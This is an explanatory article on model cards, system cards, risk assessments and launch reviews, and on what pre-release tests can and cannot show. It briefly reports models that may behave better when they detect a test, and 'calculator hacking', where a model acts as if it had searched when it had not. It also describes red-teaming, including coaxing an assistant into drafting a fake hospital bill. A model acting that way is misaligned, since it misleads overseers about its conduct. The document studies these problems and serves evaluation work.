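# Model cards, launch reviews and pre-deployment risk assessments: what they show about an AI system and what they miss

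## What model cards, risk assessments and launch reviews are

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a trained AI model. It describes the model's intended use, its test results, where it fails and what ethical questions it raises. A pre-deployment risk assessment is the developer's structured judgement of what harm a system could cause, how likely that harm is and what would reduce it. A launch review is a company's internal procedure for deciding whether to release the system, and on what conditions. Developers often use the same test results in all three, but outsiders usually see only the model card.

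Model cards, risk assessments and launch reviews concern a system's readiness, meaning that it has met the conditions its developer or a regulator sets for release. A card can document readiness in detail and still leave a reader unsure about the system's behaviour in use, which is what it does after release with real users, inputs, tools and institutions. Much of the research on these documents is about this difference between readiness and behaviour in use.

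### One product, from finished model to release

Suppose a company has just trained a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. The company wants to offer it to the public as a chat assistant and sell access to other firms, including a travel insurer that plans to use it to answer customers' questions about claims.

At this point the company has only the model, which is a large file of numbers. Its engineers start by comparing it with other models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand exam questions with known answers. Running a benchmark is a form of offline evaluation, which means testing on prepared inputs, without real users. Engineers and managers use the scores to decide whether the model is good enough to turn into a product.

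The company then builds a system around the model by adding a chat window, written instructions that precede every conversation, a search tool, and filters that block some requests and answers. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, repeats a common comparison of the model to an engine, which needs a chassis, wheels and steering to go anywhere. Testing at this stage includes red-teaming, in which people or other programs try to make the system misbehave as an attacker would, for instance by coaxing the assistant into drafting a fake hospital bill. Red-teaming finds failures that nobody had thought to include in a benchmark, which only measures the failure rate on known questions.

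Safety staff combine these results in the risk assessment. For the insurer's use, they might note that a wrong answer about cover could cost a traveller thousands, that such answers are fairly likely, and that forcing the assistant to quote the policy would make them rarer. If the model is among the most capable, the company may also have a safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability (such as helping to make weapons) to tests, safeguards and release decisions. Managers from the product, legal, security and safety teams typically receive the assessment and hold the launch review, though the steps vary by company. They can approve the release, refuse it, ask for more tests, or approve it for a small group of users first.

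The company publishes the card around the day of release. Researchers, regulators, journalists and the insurer's developers read it. By then the company has already decided to release the model, so the card helps other people make their own decisions. The insurer has to choose whether to build on the model and what checks of its own to add. It connects through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another and get answers back, while the model stays on the company's computers. The insurer adds its own instructions and policy documents, which creates a new system that the company has never tested.

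Once the assistant is in use, the results also depend on the people using it and their circumstances. A stranded traveller may type half a question on a phone in a language the insurer did not plan for, or a clerk may pay a claim because the assistant called it valid. Online evaluation, which measures a system on live traffic or real users, becomes possible only at this stage. It can track, for example, the share of answers that customers dispute. A limited release can supply some of this evidence early. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reported that early users of the image generator had made over 3 million images in about a month, and that the company had improved its text filters in that time.

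### The model card proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gave model cards their name and format. Eight of its nine authors worked at Google, and they presented it at a conference in January 2019. They objected that developers released models with almost no information about how well the models worked and for whom, so systematic errors came to light only after release, when the people harmed spoke up. For example, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, discovered that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She and Timnit Gebru later tested commercial gender classifiers and found nearly perfect results for lighter-skinned men but error rates as high as 33% for darker-skinned women.

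"Model Cards for Model Reporting" mainly asks developers to state what a model is for, so that fewer people use it for unsuitable purposes, and to break down test results by group and by combinations of groups. It bases its argument for combinations on a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The court concluded that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women and many Black workers. But the women it hired were white secretaries and the Black workers were men in the factories, so the separate figures for each group hid the fact that Black women had no chance of a job.

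The proposed card is one or two pages long and has nine sections:

- Model details: who built the model, when, which version it is, what type, under what licence, and where to send questions.
- Intended use: the uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope.
- Factors: the groups of people, instruments (such as cameras) and environments across which performance may vary.
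- Metrics: the measures of performance, any cut-off for a decision, and how the developer estimated uncertainty.
- Evaluation data: the test sets, the reasons for choosing them, and how the developer prepared them.
- Training data: the same information where possible, or at least how the groups are distributed in the data.
- Quantitative analyses: the results for each factor and for combinations of factors.
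- Ethical considerations: sensitive data, effects on health or safety, possible harms and what the developer did about them.
- Caveats and recommendations: whatever remains, such as groups missing from the test data.

Most of the later sections depend on the statement of intended use. Without it, a developer can't tell which groups matter, which kind of error is worse or what a representative test set would contain. The paper gives the example of surveillance, where the people watching want few missed detections and the people being watched want few false ones.

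### The smile detector and the toxicity classifier

The paper's first sample card describes a model that decides whether a face in a photograph is smiling. Mitchell and colleagues trained and tested it on separate parts of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. They intended it for low-stakes uses such as finding pictures of smiling people in an album or describing a picture to a blind person. They ruled out using it to detect emotion because the people who labelled the photographs had judged only what the faces looked like.

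The card reports four error rates. Write TP for smiling faces that the model labels as smiling, TN for unsmiling faces that it labels as unsmiling, FP for unsmiling faces it labels as smiling, and FN for smiling faces it misses:

- False positive rate, FP / (FP + TN): the share of unsmiling faces that the model gets wrong.
- False negative rate, FN / (FN + TP): the share of smiling faces that it gets wrong.
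- False discovery rate, FP / (FP + TP): the share of "smiling" labels that are wrong.
- False omission rate, FN / (FN + TN): the share of "not smiling" labels that are wrong.

The model gives each photograph a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a smile. At that cut-off, all four error rates lie between 0.04 and 0.14. The card plots them, with 95% confidence intervals, for men and women, for younger and older people, and for each combination of sex and age. Older men have a much higher false discovery rate than any other group, so when the model labels an older man as smiling, it is wrong unusually often. Men as a whole have a higher false negative rate, so the model misses a larger share of their smiles. The paper concludes that the detector may not suit a diverse audience, and that it is most useful where spotting a smile matters more than confirming that there is none.

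The high false discovery rate for older men could mean that the model handles their faces badly, or that older men smile less in these photographs. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 photographs, and in both the model wrongly labels 6% of unsmiling faces as smiling and misses 10% of smiling ones. If 500 people in the first group are smiling, the model produces 450 correct "smiling" labels and 30 wrong ones, a false discovery rate of about 6%. If only 300 people in the second group are smiling, it produces 270 correct labels and 42 wrong ones, a rate of over 13%. The rates differ only because fewer people in the second group are smiling. A reader has to compare all four rates to tell which explanation applies to older men.

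Gaps of this kind are common in smile detectors, and an overall score doesn't show them. A talk on fairness testing, transcribed on VoiceTube, describes another detector that was 86% accurate overall. Its false positive rate was about 4% for young faces and about 11% for the rest.

Under "factors", the sample card also lists race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as things that may matter but were not tested. It could report results only by age and gender, because CelebA has labels for those. The photographs show celebrities, and the test photographs come from the same collection as the training ones. The card therefore shows how the detector performs on pictures like those it was trained on, and gives reasons why results might differ on ordinary family photographs.

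The second sample card covers TOXICITY, a classifier from the Google unit Jigsaw that scores how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. Its developers meant it to help human moderators and ruled out fully automated moderation. The researchers tested it on artificial sentences, swapping one identity term for another, because real comments about some groups contain so much abuse that a model can learn to treat the group's name as a sign of toxicity. Pinned AUC measures, on a scale up to 1, how well the scores separate toxic from harmless comments about one group when these are mixed with comments about other groups. Version 1 did poorly on sentences with "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and version 5 did much better.

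Users of version 1 had already noticed the problem. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a card at launch might have exposed it earlier, which is plausible because the test is easy to run. But they chose the test for their card knowing what users had found. The example therefore shows that a developer can describe a known failure clearly, but it is weaker evidence that routinely writing a card would have revealed an unknown one.

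"Model Cards for Model Reporting" says that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of its creators, and that standards are unlikely, at least in the near term, to prevent misleading cards. It recommends using cards alongside outside audits, adversarial testing and user feedback. It also assumes that a developer will publish a card only after a careful review has found that the foreseeable benefits of release outweigh the foreseeable risks, so the card describes a model that has already passed review.

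### Datasheets and FactSheets

Two similar kinds of documentation slightly predate the model card. One is the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* for the data from which models learn. They took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they collected the data, what it contains, how they gathered, cleaned and labelled it, what others should use it for, and who distributes and maintains it. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and opposed automating the process, because they wanted the creators to think as they filled in the sheet. They also stated that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

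Gebru and colleagues point out that the comparison with electronics also raises a concern, because components end up in systems that may behave very differently from their parts. A small flaw in a capacitor can matter a great deal in one circuit and hardly at all in another.

In *FactSheets*, a proposal from IBM, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) wanted to document the service that a customer reaches through an API. Such a service may combine many models, such as a speech translator that uses separate models to recognise, translate and speak. They argued that a system made of safe components can still be unsafe, and that a careful builder may be able to make a safe system out of unsafe components. They based the proposal on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard, usually on the strength of its own tests. Because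 a supplier free to choose its metrics and test conditions may choose flattering ones, they proposed standardising the tests so precisely that customers could repeat them, which would avoid the expense of outside testing.

Model cards and datasheets have become popular. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that the papers introducing them have each been cited more than 2,000 times, and that Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, has adopted model cards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations require a datasheet before admitting any training dataset to their registries.

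### General-purpose models and the move to system cards

The model card format was harder to apply to GPT-2 than to a single-purpose system such as a smile detector, because GPT-2 could continue any text that a user gave it. OpenAI released this language model in stages during 2019, and *GPT-2 1.5B release*, its announcement of the largest version that November, mentions a card based on the proposal of Mitchell and colleagues. In the card, as quoted on Hugging Face, OpenAI named AI researchers and practitioners as the intended users and listed other uses that it believed "likely", including writing assistance, fiction, games and chat bots. OpenAI did not support uses that require the text to be true, and it advised against building GPT-2 into systems that interact with people unless the deployer first studied the biases relevant to the intended use.

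The advice was sensible, but it left the central part of the card to someone else. Without a specific use in mind, a developer cannot say which groups to compare or which errors matter most, and no test set can represent the inputs of everyone who might use the model to generate text. The travel insurer would have to make those choices and build a test set for its own customers.

Developers of general-purpose models also began to ask what harm a model could do in anyone's hands. OpenAI was already doing this with GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell had people rate the credibility of its output, and the largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next smaller one. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that the model could be trained further to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI treated the small gain in credibility as a reason for release, but conceded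 that it could not be aware of all threats. The company published this work as a list of findings, but it was in effect a risk assessment. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (Kennedy-Mayo and Gord, 2024) proposes building this change into model cards by replacing the "ethical considerations" section with one on trustworthiness and another on risk management.

The other change was from documenting single models to documenting whole systems, which Meta argued for in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022). One image classifier may help to remove harmful posts in one product and to recommend posts in another, so a card about the classifier leaves out most of what a user would want to know. Meta's first system card explained how Instagram orders the posts in a person's feed. Meta later published 22 system cards for its recommender systems, written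 for non-experts.

OpenAI used the name "system card" for something closer to a safety report. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), for an image generator, cites both model cards and system cards as inspiration. It lists protections outside the model, such as refusals by ChatGPT and classifiers that screen the user's request. The *GPT-4o System Card* covers capabilities, limitations, safety tests, outside assessments and the evaluations that OpenAI's safety framework requires. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a system that could search the web and reason before generating an image.

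A document's name is not a reliable sign of what it contains. Sidhpurwala and colleagues say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta publish system cards, and they treat Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" as the equivalent. Google still uses the name "model card" for its general-purpose Gemini models. On its page about *Model Cards*, Google describes today's cards as technical artefacts for developers, whereas Mitchell and colleagues had also hoped to reach people affected by a model.

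A system card covers the system its developer ships, not the travel insurer's version, which has its own instructions and documents. Even the system the developer ships may keep changing. Meta warned that its systems constantly learn and change and that it keeps testing new versions on some of its users, so a single card may not be equally relevant to every reader. As a partial remedy, it proposed looking into showing on each card when it was last updated.

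## What can be inferred from tests done before release

Before release, a company knows how its system did on a set of tests and wants to know how it will behave with real users. Suppose the travel insurer's assistant passes every test that the insurer gives it. To conclude that the assistant will also behave well with customers, the insurer has to assume five things:

- It tested enough cases for the failures that matter to show up.
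- The test cases resemble what customers will send, both in kind and in proportion.
- The model behaves the same way during a test as it does at other times.
- The system that customers use is the one that the insurer tested.
- Customers, staff and institutions act as the insurer expected.

Any of these premises can be false even if the insurer ran its tests carefully and reported them honestly. Statistics can help with the premises about the number and choice of cases, but the others depend on the model, the engineering and the people involved.

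### How many clean tests are enough

If the insurer runs 10,000 test conversations and finds no wrong answer about cover, the true failure rate could still be above zero. If each conversation independently has a chance p of failing, the chance of n conversations without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance, so it solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is about 3/n, or 0.03% for 10,000 conversations.

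If an assistant completes 10,000 test trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, it would fail about 30,000 times in 100 million conversations. The real number may be much smaller, or even zero, but the tests can't rule out 30,000. To lower the bound to one failure in 100 million conversations, a company would need 300 million trials without a failure.

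Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. It comes from medicine, where a small trial without complications can make a treatment look safe. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the warning that a count of zero does not mean the risk is zero.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the rule to AI safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Kaur also calculated that a model that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 59% chance of refusing all 520, while one that fails once in 100 has only a 0.5% chance. A perfect score is good evidence against common failures but very weak evidence against rare ones.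 To keep the chance of a falsely clean result below 5%, a tester needs 299 prompts for a failure rate of one in 100, but almost 30,000 for a rate of one in 10,000.

These figures assume independent trials, but the prompts in a test set are often related. Prompt writers tend to produce many variants of a few templates, and testers learn less from 25 versions of one question than from 25 different questions. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 10,000 prompts provide about as much information as 2,900 independent ones. The 30,000 possible failures then become roughly 100,000.

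What a company counts also matters. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Users receive responses, so they need to know what share of responses are harmful, which can't be calculated from the card.

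In red-teaming, Kaur counts an expert's whole conversation with a model as one trial, even if the expert sends a hundred messages, each building on the last reply. A single trial can still be strong evidence if the expert usually breaks unsafe models and rarely breaks safe ones. Suppose the expert succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failed attempt is then nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. With a fixed set of prompts, a tester would need about 4,400 of them, with no failures, to get equally strong evidence that a model fails once in 2,000 requests rather than once in 1,000. But a company can only treat a red team's failed attempt as strong evidence if it has measured the team's success rate on a model it knows to be unsafe, and Kaur reports that companies almost never publish that rate.

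### Whether the test cases resemble real use

A test that finds no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for inputs like those tested. If the insurer wrote its 10,000 test questions in complete English sentences, the bound of 3 in 10,000 does not apply when a stranded traveller types half a question in Portuguese.

Testers often deliberately choose test cases that differ from real use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026), a perspective article that borrows from older work on software reliability, distinguishes debug testing from acceptance testing. In debug testing, engineers look for faults to fix, so they pick hard or suspicious cases. In acceptance testing, they want to know how often the system will fail in use, so they sample cases in the same proportions as users will send them.

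The number of faults that debug testing finds is a poor guide to reliability. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the faults were so obscure that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

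Reliability also depends on the user's mix of tasks. In another of Zhao's examples, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. The same model, with the same card, would succeed about 87% of the time for a customer whose work is nine-tenths like the first test and one-tenth like the second, and about 59% of the time for a customer with the opposite mix.

Safety benchmarks differ measurably from ordinary use. Kaur compared two of them with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmarks may still be good tests of deliberate misuse, since the real queries came from ordinary users and attackers may well send prompts like those in the benchmarks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

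As with the smile detector, the share of flags that are wrong depends on how common the target is, so a test with an unrealistic mix of cases can mislead even if the system handles each kind equally well in use. Suppose the insurer adds a classifier that flags requests for forged documents, such as fake hospital bills. Its recall is 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the forgery requests, and its specificity is 99%, meaning that it lets through 99% of the honest ones. The insurer also wants to know the classifier's precision, which is one minus the false discovery rate, or the share of flagged requests that really are attempts at forgery:

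precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of all requests that ask for a forgery. In a test set it is often a half, because balanced sets are convenient. In real traffic it might be one in 1,000. For 100,000 requests, the results are:

| | Half are forgery requests | One in 1,000 is |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery requests | 50,000 | 100 |
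| Forgery requests flagged | 45,000 | 90 |
| Honest requests | 50,000 | 99,900 |
| Honest requests flagged | 500 | 999 |
| Precision | 98.9% | about 8% |

Almost every flag is correct in the test, but in use, eleven out of twelve flags are for honest customers. If the insurer blocks every flagged request, it will turn away 999 honest people to stop 90 forgeries. The system would need a specificity of about 99.9% for even half of its flags to be correct.

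In its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI describes testing its filters with prompts written to produce forbidden images. With the model's reasoning mode off, 685 of the 3,112 resulting images (22%) broke the rules, and the filters caught 658 of those, a recall of 96.1%. OpenAI warned that the prompts were not representative of real traffic. It didn't say how many acceptable images the filters would have blocked, so readers can't calculate how often a block would be a mistake in ordinary use.

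### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Since 2025, researchers have tried to overcome the limits of the rule of three by getting more information from each test. The rule counts each trial only as a pass or a fail. But a language model's output is partly random, so the same question can produce a thousand refusals and one harmful answer. Two models that both pass can therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to fail.

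Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five small open models each of 313 harmful questions 10,000 times. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. Over 10,000 attempts at each question, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. A popular assistant may well receive a common question that many times from different users.

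Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these small probabilities to forecast what would happen with many more questions. They estimated the probability p that the model would produce the unwanted behaviour for each test question, then used the riskiest questions to examine how the highest p grows as the number of questions increases. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, suggests that for many distributions, −ln p for the riskiest question falls by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

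Suppose −ln p is 16 for the riskiest of 100 questions and 8 for the riskiest of 1,000, where p is the probability that a question produces the behaviour. If −ln p keeps halving with each tenfold increase in questions, it will be 4 for the riskiest of 10,000 and 2 for the riskiest of 100,000. The corresponding probabilities are one in 9 million, one in 3,000, about 2% and about 14%. A developer who tested 1,000 questions once each would probably see nothing wrong, yet could forecast that some question among 100,000 would produce the behaviour about one time in seven.

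In tests on Anthropic's models from 2024, the forecast for the riskiest question was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. A simpler statistical model did worse and underestimated the risk more than twice as often. The method assumes that the test questions come from the same distribution as the questions asked after release. It also fits its line to only the ten riskiest test questions, so an unlucky sample can skew the forecast. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many questions as they had tested, but the ratio may be far larger in a real release. In most of the experiments, they measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer takes many more samples.

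Other researchers make failures more common in the test and then correct for it, a technique called importance sampling. If difficult questions make up 1% of real use but half of the test, the tester multiplies each failure on a difficult question by 0.02. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates on failure-prone questions in this way and finds that models with over 99.9% accuracy can still differ by a factor of 2.4 in their estimated failure rates. Angell and colleagues applied the idea to answers by altering a model's internal activity to make it less safe, collecting its answers, and weighting each one by how likely the original model was to write it. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with plain repetition. Their method requires the model's weights, so outsiders with only API access can't use it.

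Angell and colleagues also found that the exact wording of a question can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. They estimated that Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for one rewording of it. They could predict the worst risks among 70% of their reworded questions from the other 30%. But the same program had written all of them, and real users would vary their questions in ways that the program did not.

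*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model will produce extremely long output, using as few as 200 queries and no access beyond sending prompts and reading the answers. The method approaches a rare event in stages. For example, if one prompt in ten passes a first level of severity, and one in ten of those passes a second, then one in 100 passes both. But the method generates its prompts by turning random numbers into strings of tokens, the pieces of text that models read, so the paper presents its probabilities as a way to compare models and cautions against reading them as rates in real use.

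OpenAI has come closest to forecasting how a model will behave in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies was the forecast, which the researchers checked after release by running the same grader on real traffic. They studied about 1.3 million conversations, and for GPT-5.4 they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates.

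The forecasts were better than OpenAI's usual test at predicting large changes. That test uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and OpenAI relies on it for system cards and launch decisions. When the real rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. On the same kinds of misbehaviour, the usual test was right 54% of the time, which is close to chance. This is direct evidence that an accurate result in a system card can still be a poor guide to what will change after release.

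Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, however, simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, largely because many of them did. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a typical error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2.

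The method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and it relies on people using the new model much as they used the old one. It also depends on data outsiders don't have. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with a public collection of older chats, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. They left out business and API traffic, so their results provide little information about the insurer's assistant.

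### The same model in the same system

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. More test cases do not help here, because the model could behave well in all of them.

Even a model that behaves consistently may be used in a different system from the one tested. Zhao lists what a tester has to hold fixed: the model's weights, its written instructions, the settings that control how randomly it picks words, the documents it can search, the filters, the stored answers it may reuse, and the rules that route a request to one model or another. A change to any of these can invalidate the result. The insurer changes the instructions and the documents on its first day, and the developer may later make unannounced changes.

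Small differences between a test and real use can change the results. Zhao cites an experiment in which Llama-2-13B's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points when researchers changed the prompt's layout but not its meaning. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking seems to have failed for a similar reason. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the software used for the simulation and the software that serves real users. They estimate that without those differences, their worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Agents that edit files or send requests to other programs are even harder to simulate, because a faithful test has to recreate everything they can interact with.

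### Users, institutions and the whole setting

Even if the insurer tested the right system on the right questions, it may be wrong about how people will use the answers. For example, it may have assumed that a clerk would check each answer before paying a claim, but a clerk with 200 claims to process may stop checking. The assistant then behaves as it did in the tests, but its errors cost money because no one catches them.

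An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that risk assessments should cover the whole social and technical setting. Most current frameworks start from a component, usually the model, and ask what harm it could cause. The essay recommends starting from a harm and working back through all the people, organisations and machines that contribute to it. Its main analogy is Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. Authorities then spent $14.5 billion on flood defences because they saw the broken levee as the cause. But the deaths were also due to run-down public services and other crumbling infrastructure, which a better levee does not repair.

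The essay also objects to treating unexpected use as the user's fault. Some people have very long conversations with chatbots, which can weaken the model's safety training, and a test made of short exchanges would miss this. Carmakers have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their cars, even when the contract forbids it. On this view, a developer that lists a use as out of scope should still consider what will happen when people use the system that way.

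*Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) shows what such an assessment might look like in practice, using two projects in a large public school system. One tool estimated young children's body measurements from photographs, and the other analysed recordings of children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. Both worked well enough to go further, but the projects stalled. The photograph project collected its first data and built an early model within two months, then took more than six months longer to get approval and access at other schools. Before the speech tool could expand, reviewers wanted limits on who could see a child's risk score, safeguards against stigmatising labels, and a procedure for referring children to qualified help.

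From these cases, Legara and colleagues concluded that an institution receiving a system needs workable procedures, suitable data, people able to review the output, money beyond the pilot, and a legal basis. Without qualified reviewers, they warn, human oversight can exist in name only. The cases show that a school system could have a technically promising tool and still not be ready to use it, which no test of the tool would have revealed. Both tools stalled before wide use, so the cases are not evidence that a well-tested model did harm in an unprepared institution.

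It is hard to decide who should assess the whole setting. A developer with thousands of API customers can't study every claims office, and the insurer can't inspect how the developer trained the model. Supporters of testing the model itself point out that a safeguard added to the model can reduce misuse in every product built on it. The Knight essay proposes that the companies deploying a system assess its particular uses, with help from outside experts. That division of labour seems sensible, but it means the developer's model card could never be the whole assessment.

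### Checking as a ritual

A more radical criticism is that checking can become disconnected from the work it is supposed to check. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, made this argument in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), after auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors can seldom observe good teaching or care directly, so they check the organisation's system for controlling quality, such as its written procedures and whether staff kept the required records. The organisation learns to produce what auditors can check. Its records may then stop reflecting the actual work, or the work may change to suit the records. In both cases the audit reassures people, and hardly anyone asks whether it has improved the teaching or care.

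If the argument holds for AI, a launch review will confirm that staff ran the tests and filled in every section of the card, but nobody will check whether the results predicted anything. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes related worries. Some researchers accuse companies of "safetywashing", or using evaluations to look safe. The legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger argued in 2006 that corporate routines can distort compliance by "filtering out the very information about risk and change" that regulators want. Such distortion can happen without dishonesty, because staff naturally fit new duties into existing procedures.

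Power describes a tendency, which doesn't prove that any particular review is empty. One way to judge a review is to check whether a bad result can stop a release, and whether anyone later compares the predictions with what happened. OpenAI's simulation does well on the second point, because the researchers committed to their forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance and published the one that was wrong by a factor of 21. A card that lists only test scores contains no predictions to check in this way.

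Defenders of model cards reply that the cards were meant to inform people, so it is unfair to criticise them for failing to certify anything. Mitchell and colleagues did recommend using cards alongside outside audits and other checks, and Legara and colleagues say that cards make a model's intended use and limits more visible. This is a good defence of the cards, but it is less help to a company that uses the same test results to decide on a release. Whatever the card was for, the company is inferring that a model that passes the tests will behave well.

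Another argument for early tests is that they catch faults while they are easier to fix. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues for much more checking after release, but concedes that corrections at that stage have to be quick, which rules out retraining the whole model. Before release, a company still has time to retrain it. Tests meant to find faults also don't need to resemble real use. If a strange prompt makes an insurer's assistant invent a policy clause, the insurer has learned something useful, however rare the prompt.

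This reply justifies the testing, but it supports a much weaker conclusion than "the system will behave well". Kaur points out that testers can show a model is capable of giving a harmful answer by reproducing one, but they can't show that it is incapable, however many tests it passes.

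## How companies say their launch reviews and risk assessments work

Because tests can't prove that a system is safe, someone at the company has to decide how much evidence is enough. Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies and annual reports describing how they make this decision, and journalists have reported on a few internal documents. Companies with many products generally run two procedures. In one, they check ordinary AI products, like a feature that summarises emails, for harms such as unfair treatment or bad medical advice. In the other, which applies only to the most capable models, they assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack.

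### Intake and impact assessment at Microsoft

Suppose Microsoft is building the travel insurer's claims assistant as a custom system. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the team first answers a few factual questions, and software uses the answers to assign requirements to the project. This triage lets people without specialist training start a review, but it relies on what they write. If the team describes an assistant that only explains policies, and the insurer later uses it to refuse claims, the review will have started from the wrong description. Microsoft has added quality checks to make sure projects receive suitable requirements.

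Those requirements come from Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, which the company has rewritten in the past year. The new version has one chapter for AI that Microsoft develops and another for third-party AI that it deploys. Some requirements apply to every model, platform or application, while others apply only in certain scenarios, such as agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) or emotionally sensitive conversations.

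The 2022 version of the Standard gives the order of the steps in more detail. Microsoft (2022) told teams to complete an impact assessment early, typically while defining the product, and to get it approved before development started. In the template, Microsoft asks how the system will solve the problem behind each intended use. The team then lists everyone with a stake in the system, along with the possible benefits and harms for each. For the claims assistant, the row for travellers might list "faster answers" as a benefit and "wrongly refused claims" as a harm.

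An assessment organised by intended use can miss unintended uses. In their review of the field, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

Microsoft has two ways of picking out the riskier projects. Its Office of Responsible AI keeps a list of restricted uses, which face specific limits on development or deployment, as the company told the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. A team must also report its project as a "sensitive use" if foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

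- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare would;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict someone's human rights, for example through cameras that discourage public assembly.

The claims assistant would probably qualify if it helped decide who gets emergency treatment abroad, but probably not if it only looked up office hours.

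Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft employees submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review, or about ten per working day. More than 450 cases went to the sensitive-uses team in the same period. Nearly 30% of those were custom systems for customers, and about one in ten of the custom systems was for financial services. Microsoft gives no count of refusals in its account of release decisions, so these figures show the reviewers' workload but not how strict they were.

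### Testing, conditions and exceptions

Under the 2022 Standard, a team had to write down its release criteria and explain how it would test them. For fairness, the team set a minimum performance for every group of users and a maximum gap between groups. For human oversight, it had to test whether people could carry out their oversight role, using a nearly finished version of the system under realistic conditions. That test could show that a claims clerk had too many cases to check, if the team gave the clerk a realistic number.

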